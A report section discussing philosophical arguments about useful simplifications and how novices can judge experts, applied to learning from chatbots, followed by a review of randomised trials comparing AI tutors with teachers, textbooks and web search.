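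## Philosophical arguments about useful falsehoods and trusting a teacher

People who reply that all learning starts from simplifications are usually thinking of examples like the planetary atom. Philosophers have asked why such falsehoods help, and how someone who knows little about a subject can decide whom to trust on it. Their arguments help to settle which false accounts should count as wrong framings in the first step of the worry, and what evidence a learner has in the second. They can't establish how often any of the four steps happens.

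### Lies-to-children

In 1994, the biologist Jack Cohen and the mathematician Ian Stewart named teachers' simplifications *lies-to-children*. These are simple and often technically false explanations that get a learner started and that later lessons improve on. They thought that the full truth was too complicated for human minds, and that any description people can grasp therefore has to be a lie of this kind.

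Chemistry teachers use a series of useful falsehoods to explain acids. Students first learn that an acid releases hydrogen ions in water. Later they learn that an acid gives a hydrogen ion to another substance, with or without water, and later still that an acid accepts a pair of electrons. Each definition covers more cases than the one before, and students can still use the first for ordinary solutions in water.

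If every description is a lie-to-children, though, the label can't separate a good first account from a bad one. In *Telling Lies to Children* (2011), geophysicist Kim Kastens and her daughter Dana Chayes, then 15, offer some conditions that might. They warn that a lie students must later unlearn can get in the next teacher's way. To avoid this, they want the teacher to understand the truth beyond the lie and to have a plan for the lessons that follow.

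### A falsehood with a known range

The ordinary rule for adding speeds meets both conditions. Suppose two cars drive towards each other, each at 30 metres per second relative to the road. Asked how fast one driver sees the other approaching, a student will add the speeds and answer 60 metres per second. This is strictly false. According to special relativity, the speed is

(*u* + *v*) ÷ (1 + *uv*/*c*²),

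where *u* and *v* are the two speeds and *c* is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. The simple sum is too high by a fraction *uv*/*c*² of the true value. For the cars, that is 900 ÷ (9 × 10¹⁶), or about one part in 10¹⁴. If they could keep up these speeds for a year, the error in the distance would come to about a fiftieth of a millimetre.

| Speed of each object | Simple sum | Speed according to relativity | Error in the simple sum |
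|---|---|---|---|
| 30 metres per second | 60 metres per second | Almost exactly 60 metres per second | 1 part in 10¹⁴ |
| 1% of the speed of light | 2% | 1.9998% | 1 part in 10,000 |
| 10% of the speed of light | 20% | 19.8% | 1% |
| 50% of the speed of light | 100% | 80% | 25% |

Physicists therefore know both where the simple rule works and what replaces it. A later teacher doesn't have to make students unlearn the old rule, because the new formula reduces to it at low speeds.

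The misreading of the 5% significance level is also nearly right in some cases, but it is harder for a student to tell which ones. A student who has heard that the rule for speeds works far below the speed of light can tell when to stop using it, because the speeds are given in the question. The error in the misreading depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true and on the power of the tests, and neither is part of the misreading. A warning about its limits would have to introduce both, and a student who understood that warning would no longer hold the misreading.

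This comparison is an inference from the two formulas, but it suggests a general test for simplifications. Learners can move beyond a simplification more easily if they can tell from the simplification alone when it is about to no longer apply.

### Falsehoods that experts keep

Cohen and Stewart's examples are mostly stages that a student passes through. *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin's post on the Imperfect Cognitions blog about her book of the same title, defends falsehoods that experts never give up. Scientists use models they know to be false, and they expect better models to replace them, "but not … the unvarnished truth". A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as single points when they calculate orbits.

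Elgin calls such models *felicitous falsehoods*. They differ from the facts in ways that don't matter for their purpose, and they draw attention to a feature they share with the world. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) adds that scientists should neglect some details, because too much information hides patterns.

Her opponents reply that understanding must rest on truths. The philosopher Tamer Nawar makes this objection using the gas law *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of an idealised gas. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but scientists could believe that gases *approximately* obey it, which is true. Another philosopher, Insa Lawler, argues that a scientist who uses a false model extracts only the true part, so the falsehood helps people reach understanding but isn't part of it.

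In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) answers that scientists need the law itself as a premise in their calculations, and that "approximately" can't always take its place. She also doubts that anyone can do the extraction Lawler describes. The model may be the only thing that connects an explanation to what scientists observe, so once they discard it, they may have no reason to believe what remains. *True Enough, by Catherine Z. Elgin* (2020), a review in the philosophy journal *Mind*, argues that her main argument fails and that her view rules out simple comparisons of how well people understand something.

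Neither side's defence of scientists extends automatically to beginners, so the outcome of this dispute matters less to them than it may seem. Elgin wants people to *accept* falsehoods, meaning to be willing and able to use them in reasoning, while knowing that they are false and hold only within limits. A beginner who takes a chatbot's simplification for the truth is not doing this. The beginner also cannot do what Lawler requires, which is to separate the true part of a model from the false part, because that takes knowledge of the subject.

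Yet people can make progress from a falsehood they sincerely believe. Copernicus thought the earth's orbit was a circle, a mistake Elgin considers too central to dismiss. He still understood the earth's motion better than astronomers who thought the earth stood still. In this report's terms, he had the right framing, that the earth moves around the sun, and one wrong detail. Later astronomers could replace the circle with an ellipse and keep the rest.

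Elgin's account also implies that felicitous falsehoods that are useful separately may not be useful together, whereas true statements remain true when combined. Physicists sometimes treat the nucleus of an atom as a drop of liquid and sometimes as having a rigid shell. Each picture works for certain problems, but together they make no sense. Elgin adds that such pictures can fail when people apply them to a new problem. A learner who asks a chatbot ten scattered questions could get a good simplification each time and still go wrong by combining them into one account. This application to learners is an inference, because Elgin is writing about scientists, who know which model suits which problem.

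### How a novice can judge an expert

A learner who can't judge an explanation may still be able to judge where it came from. Alvin Goldman, whose view that only truths are acceptable is Elgin's main target, asked in *Experts* (2001) how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Most of what experts say is *esoteric*, meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice could use instead.

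**The experts' arguments** may reveal who knows more, even to someone who can't follow them. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman is more cautious about quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. In the master's thesis *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (2026), DuVall argues that a language model's ability to answer objections is weak evidence of what it knows. People tend to run out of answers when they run out of knowledge, but a model can always produce a reply, even if it is false.

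**Agreement among experts** counts only if they are at least partly independent, as Goldman shows with probabilities. In an example with invented figures, a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. The first expert endorses 90% of true claims like it and 30% of false ones, so an endorsement makes the odds three to one that the claim is true (90 ÷ 30), a probability of 75%. If a second expert has the same record and judges independently, a second endorsement triples the odds again, to nine to one, or 90%. But if the second expert repeats 80% of what the first one says, whether or not it is true, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 80 = 1, and the probability stays at 75%.

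Two language models trained on much of the same text probably fall somewhere between these cases. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. But a learner can doubt that two such models are independent without relying on a general principle.

**Appraisals by other experts** include degrees and professional qualifications. Goldman assumes that the people who award them have checked whether a candidate knows the field's methods and basic facts. Language models have test scores, and specialists can mark models' answers, but neither is quite the same as a degree, because most scores are based only on final answers, while a beginner depends on how the model explains the basics.

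**Interests and biases** are often the easiest of the five to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. DuVall argues that every model takes on biases from its training text, and that a developer could also train one to favour certain messages. In an introduction to statistics, the more relevant bias is probably towards confident answers, which human ratings reward.

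**A track record** may be the best evidence that an expert can be trusted. Few people can calculate when the next solar eclipse will happen, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether an astronomer was right. The esoteric claim has then become *exoteric*, meaning that a novice can check it. A car owner can also see that the engine works again without knowing how the mechanic fixed it. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend.

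Learners can build a record like this for a chatbot by asking it for things they can check, such as code that either runs or doesn't. But they can't check an explanation of what a p-value measures this way, because no event will ever make the right answer obvious to everyone. A good record on checkable questions is also weak evidence about the uncheckable ones, since audits suggest that a model's errors cluster on particular questions. The record also may not apply to the next version of the model.

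DuVall is more optimistic. Combining Goldman's list with criteria from two other philosophers, DuVall identifies eleven signs of a credible expert and concludes that a model can show eight of them, such as consistency and the ability to teach. Users would have to check each model on each subject. However, the standard is low, because a single sign is enough to make an expert minimally credible. Some of the evidence is also weak. DuVall takes a model's awareness of the date its training data ends as a sign that it knows the limits of its knowledge, but a model can state that date correctly and still give no warning about the basics it explains badly.

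Unlike a beginner with a chatbot, Goldman's novice knows that the experts disagree, and this disagreement prompts the novice to weigh the evidence. Someone who hears a single confident account has no such prompt and may never consider whether the source deserves their trust.

### Trusting an instrument and deferring to it

Perhaps a learner should trust a chatbot as they would an instrument rather than a person. DuVall reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker denies that AI systems can give testimony. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which people rightly trust over their own arithmetic because they understand well enough what it can and cannot do. By that standard, a beginner has less reason to trust a chatbot. A beginner in statistics has probably heard that chatbots make mistakes, but doesn't know which parts of statistics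 they get wrong.

Some philosophers think that a person who finds a reliable authority should let its judgement replace their own, because if the authority is right more often than they are, mixing in their own opinion will on average make the result worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that this argument is especially appealing when a layperson has no prior beliefs about the question. Most beginners are in that position. Lange rejects the argument in the case of AI, partly because he thinks AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation or incoherent reasoning, that reveal a human expert's failures.

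That claim is too strong for chatbots, which can express doubt and sometimes contradict themselves. But the experiments on checking suggest that these signs are of limited use to learners.

Lange proposes that people treat an AI's output as one reason among others, normally deferring to a system with a proven advantage but holding back in four situations: the question lies outside the area where people have tested the system, the system shows bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have evidence that the system probably didn't consider. This is sensible advice for a doctor reading a scan with an AI's help, but a beginner will seldom recognise any of these situations without outside help, and so would defer nearly every time.

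### When a chatbot makes up its own simplification

Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, gives a real example of an improvised simplification. She told ChatGPT 4 that she had seen wild flamingos at Lake Constance, in central Europe. It suggested that they had strayed from their migration route, escaped from captivity or been released. When she asked how to explain the birds to a four-year-old, its answer kept only the idea of a long journey. It compared flamingos to people who travel to see new things, and said that maybe they wanted to see the lake and say hello.

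Malfatti praises the chatbot for adapting to its listener, as a good teacher would. Its story gives birds human motives for their journey. This is surely harmless to a four-year-old, but a similar habit of thought makes natural selection hard for older students to learn. The table compares the story with adding speeds on four conditions that would make a simplification safer. Kastens and Chayes propose two of these conditions, and the other two are inferences.

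| Condition | Basis | Adding speeds | Flamingos as tourists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone chose it knowing the fuller account | Kastens and Chayes | Yes | No person chose it |
| The learner hears its limits | Inference from Elgin's account of acceptance | Seldom at school | No |
| Later teaching expects it | Kastens and Chayes | Yes | Only in part, since teachers know that children give animals human motives |
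| Its failures will show | Inference from experiments on early ideas | Yes, in physics courses | Hardly, since a wish can explain any journey |

A teacher can meet the first condition without believing what she teaches. Malfatti discusses an imaginary creationist who teaches evolution well because she knows the theory and thinks she has a duty to follow the best scientific evidence. A model without beliefs could in principle do the same. The fuller account was available to ChatGPT, which had just given Malfatti three explanations. But Zyskind's audit showed that a model can have the right answer available and still not use it in an ordinary explanation.

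Human teachers can fail this condition too. The heart specialists who taught the overstretching account of heart failure believed it, so they were passing on a mistake rather than choosing a simplification. Many of a chatbot's simplifications, though, probably come from training text in which experienced teachers had chosen them carefully. A model that explains acids in the usual order draws on those teachers' judgement, but it may not do so when it invents a new comparison.

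A learner can immediately ask a chatbot about the limits of its explanation, whereas a textbook can't answer and a student in a lecture may be too embarrassed to ask. But the learner has to think of asking, and the answer may be wrong. Malfatti's chatbot did give a warning unprompted in another test. When she asked for help persuading her friends that the earth is flat, it listed arguments that believers use and stressed that the evidence was against them. It attached no such warning to the story about the flamingos, though an adult was reading it. A model may be more likely to warn about well-known falsehoods than about small inaccuracies in an explanation, but a few exchanges with an old model can't establish that.

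Students may not need to hear the limits of a simplification. Few children who learn to add speeds hear about relativity, and this does them no harm because the error is negligible in everything they will do for years. Hearing the limits is not always enough either, since medical students made mistakes with analogies whose limits their teachers had stressed. The range of situations in which a simplification is accurate probably matters more than whether it comes with a warning.

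Courses on relativity start from the ordinary rule for adding speeds, but lecturers can't plan for an explanation that a chatbot wrote for one person. Teachers often don't know what their students heard elsewhere either, and people who teach themselves may have no later teacher. A chatbot that stores earlier conversations might do better than a new teacher, because it could retrieve a simplification it used and correct it when the learner is ready. But a learner who switches to another chatbot would lose this benefit.

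The examples differ most clearly in how they fail. If two spacecraft approach each other, each at 80% of the speed of light, adding their speeds gives 160%, and anyone who knows that nothing travels faster than light can see that the rule fails. Misreading the 5% level always gives a believable number that is too low, so the learner needs other information to discover the error. Teachers often set exercises that don't reveal such mistakes, like the arithmetic problems that let children misread the equals sign for years. A chatbot can write a more revealing exercise in seconds, but if it makes the same mistake as the learner, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

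## Trials comparing AI tutors with other ways of learning

If chatbots often left learners with lasting wrong framings, people who learned with them should understand less than people who learned in other ways. Researchers have run many trials comparing the two, and have found better results with AI tutors in some cases and worse results in others. A trial's final scores combine the effects of all four steps of the worry with those of everything else an AI tutor changes, such as how long people study and how much of the work they do themselves. Readers can learn about wrong framings from a trial only by checking who supplied the framing and what caused the difference in scores.

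### Tutors that used teachers' explanations

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with a class in a Harvard physics course for life science students. In autumn 2023, 194 students took two lessons in consecutive weeks. One group had the first lesson in class with an instructor while the other had it at home with the tutor, and the groups swapped for the second. According to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), students averaged 4.4 on the test after an AI lesson and 3.6 after a class, and their scores rose about twice as much with the AI lesson, which implies an average of about 2.8 beforehand.

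The researchers see an advantage in using AI tutoring for students' first substantial introduction to difficult material, which is when the Buffalo post advises against using a chatbot. But the course's teachers wrote instructions for each lesson, put the physics content in the prompts and vetted the tutor's feedback in advance, so the tutor did not make up its own introduction. The trial is therefore evidence that a model can deliver a good teacher's introduction, perhaps better than a class can, because students work at their own pace.

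*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial at five British secondary schools in which teachers had even more control. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, practised mathematics on a platform run by Eedi, an education company. When pupils in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform connected them at random to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted for teaching. LearnLM received explanations of the right answer and of the misconception behind the mistake. A human tutor read every message it drafted and could change it before the pupil saw it. Pupils outside the tutoring group got a written hint instead.

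| Help after a mistake | Got the same question right on the second try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column shows results from a test of transfer. The researchers estimate LearnLM's advantage over human tutors at 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may have done equally well. Pupils also reached the next topic on the same day. The researchers treat the transfer result as a sign of durable learning, but they recommend studies that follow pupils for several months.

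The tutors found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. Most were minor, such as asking for three numbers when there were two, or putting a Chinese word into an English sentence. The true number may be higher, because after the trial the tutors reviewed only the 926 drafts they had changed. Any mistake a tutor had overlooked would be among the 2,691 drafts sent unchanged, and *EduPanel* found that even experts miss many errors. LearnLM also had the correct explanation in front of it, so its error rate doesn't show how often a chatbot gives a wrong framing when it introduces a subject unaided.

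By far the largest of these trials also relied on teachers. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students over three semesters in subjects such as statistics, forecasting and machine learning. They encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes, then randomly chose which classes would use them immediately and which would wait a term. Instructors built practice tutors, role-playing exercises and coaches that asked questions instead of giving answers. The researchers compared exam results with those from earlier years, using only exams that students took without AI. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd, although the plausible range is wide (0.06 to 0.59).

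These students also had a human instructor and a full course, so they could learn the correct framing there even if a tool misled them. The researchers credit the gains to letting instructors design the tools, since trials of generic chatbots had found harm. But they didn't assign a generic chatbot to any class, so they couldn't test that explanation. Extra practice could also explain the gains. When students described what they valued most about the tools, about half mentioned practice and exam preparation.

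In Pardos and Bhandari's trial of 274 participants, ChatGPT wrote the hints itself, and learning gains did not differ significantly from those with human tutors' hints. But participants saw only hints that had passed the researchers' checks, so this trial too leaves out the mistakes an ordinary learner would see.

### Doing less of the work

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI help could leave students worse off. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI.

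KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that, in one trial, students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a test they took alone. Students with a tutoring version of GPT-4 solved 127% more and did about as well on the test as students without AI. In the abstract of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the trial's paper, the researchers suggest that students used GPT-4 as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, adds that students who had used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

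Reduced effort is a convincing explanation, but GPT-4's mistakes may have contributed. Models of that period were unreliable at school mathematics, as Pardos and Bhandari found when they checked ChatGPT's hints. The tutoring version both withheld answers and used teachers' hints, so we can't tell from the test scores whether it protected students by making them think or by giving them better explanations.

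In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Everyone got the researchers' short notes on the concepts and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken without AI straight afterwards, this half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper gives the difference as 17%. The researchers also watched recordings of what the learners did, which makes the cause of the lower scores easier to identify.

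| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Got the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

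Together, these 24 people averaged about 51%, so the people without AI must have averaged roughly two thirds. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the people without AI. These seven used GPT-4o only for explanations, so they should have done badly if its explanations had been misleading. The groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so this is only weak evidence that the damage came from people putting in less effort. The people without AI also ran into more errors while coding (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI), and their advantage was largest on questions about finding faults in code.

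*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people that compared learning from a model's summary with learning from ordinary web search. People who used summaries developed shallower knowledge, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to summaries sparing readers the work of finding sources and putting them together.

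Some of the evidence comes from advice that participants wrote after learning about a topic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 people who did not know how the writers had done their research found advice based on a model's summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* mentions as a limitation that the writers' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with more at stake might have read the summaries more carefully.

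Putting in less effort seems to hurt learning in real courses too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students did worse in supervised tests on word problems, which chatbots can easily solve. The same students' unsupervised work seemed to improve. The paper compares results over time rather than in a trial, so other changes since 2022 could explain part of the decline.

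Students can score lower on a test because they put in less effort or because they learned a wrong framing. Less effort leaves a gap in knowledge, which the next course can fill, but a wrong framing leaves a misconception. Researchers can't tell these apart from average scores, but they should be able to from the wrong answers students choose. Students who share a misconception will tend to choose the same wrong answer, while students with a gap will guess in various ways.

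### Ordinary chatbots and unfamiliar topics

Of these trials, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) comes closest to the case of a newcomer learning a field from a language model. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. One group could use AI, including a ChatGPT account running on GPT-4o, and the other could use only traditional sources. Everyone then took a test without help, and about a week later took another test and wrote a second essay, also without help.

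Students who were free to use AI averaged 7.2 percentage points above the other group's 56.3% on the first test, and 3.9 points above its 50.0% a week later. Graders also gave them better marks for the second essay. The benefits were modest. The first test had five questions, so 7.2 points is about a third of a question per student, and the estimate of the smaller gain a week later is imprecise because each group had only about 100 students. Gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among the few who had it write for them.

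These results count against the idea that an ordinary chatbot usually harms beginners. The tests covered core mechanisms as well as facts, so scores should have fallen if students had regularly adopted wrong framings from ChatGPT. But the researchers also gave everyone a link to an introductory reading of about 1,300 words, and about 30% of the students who could use AI didn't use it. Scores could also have risen on average even if a few students came away with a wrong framing. None of the students went on to a more advanced course, so the trial did not test whether such a framing would have distorted later learning.

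*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test of AI tutors. The company Handshake AI ran it with 2,383 people, who answered questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study, and got help from an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or nobody. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning any difference was probably too small to matter. One AI tutor achieved this for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for human tutoring. But the GRE mainly tests vocabulary, reasoning and school mathematics. Most of these people were improving skills they already had, so a tutor had little chance to give them a wrong introduction to a field.

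*Search or Chat?* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines for 194 people learning about debated topics, and found no significant difference in how well they reasoned or how many new arguments they gave. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people who used ChatGPT scored lower than people who used Google, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The researchers suggested that this was partly because people explored less and, unusually, partly because of the content of the answers. One participant complained that ChatGPT "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat". Other participants may not have noticed an assumption like that, which is part of a framing and could shape everything a learner reads about food.

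Few trials include delayed tests, and those that do are hard to interpret. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), people who had learned from a chatbot answered an average of 2.93 out of five questions correctly a day later, compared with 2.07 for people who had read an essay. Scores varied so much within each group that the difference was not significant. In a follow-up test in *Althea* (2026), a study of fact-checking, people who had searched for evidence themselves judged 77% of claims correctly, compared with about 58% for people who had used an AI assistant. But only 46% of the searchers returned for the follow-up, compared with more than 70% of the assistant's users. The searchers who returned may have been the most diligent.

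Combining many studies in a meta-analysis doesn't solve these problems. *The calculator analogy* describes the results of four 2025 meta-analyses on language models as generally positive, but notes that nobody has yet studied the long-term effects. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 randomised trials in which health students used language models as personal learning aids. Students gained 0.53 standard deviations on average. But results varied so much between trials that a new trial's result could plausibly fall anywhere from a large loss to a very large gain (−0.81 to 1.88), and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

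### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with people who know nothing about a subject where the framing matters, such as statistics. Researchers would randomly assign some to learn the basics from an ordinary chatbot, with no prepared prompts or notes, and others to spend the same amount of time learning from a good textbook. Everyone would then take the same advanced course and a test some months later. A third group could go straight into the course, to show whether a flawed introduction is worse than none.

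Experts would have to read the conversations and record which learners received a wrong framing. Otherwise, a good result could mean either that the chatbot gave a good introduction or that learners recovered from a bad one. A short test before the course would show who had adopted the framing. Eedi's questions are a useful model because each wrong option matches a known misconception. One question could ask what share of significant results are false alarms when a laboratory tests only useless drugs. A learner who chooses 5% has probably misread the significance level, while one who has never understood it might choose anything.

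Average exam scores would be a poor way to detect the harm. Suppose that 16 learners in every 1,000 end up with a lasting wrong framing, as in the invented example used to introduce the four steps, and that each loses 50 marks out of 100 because of it. The average falls by only 0.8 marks. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 marks, the number of students needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

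2 × 7.84 × (20 ÷ 0.8)² = 9,800,

where 7.84 is a constant that follows from the 80% chance and the usual 5% significance level.

Researchers could use far fewer students if they chose a topic that chatbots often frame wrongly and tested students on the framing itself. If half of the introductions were wrong and the other steps were as likely as before, 8% of the chatbot's learners would keep the wrong framing (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08). If 2% of textbook learners had the same misconception, about 200 students in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

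Keeping the textbook group away from chatbots for months would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the group assigned to work without AI used it, even though the sessions were short and the instructions forbade it. Companies would also replace the chatbot before the trial ended, so its error rate would be out of date. Results on whether learners notice a wrong framing, adopt it and later recover should stay useful for longer, because they depend more on the learners and the course than on the model.
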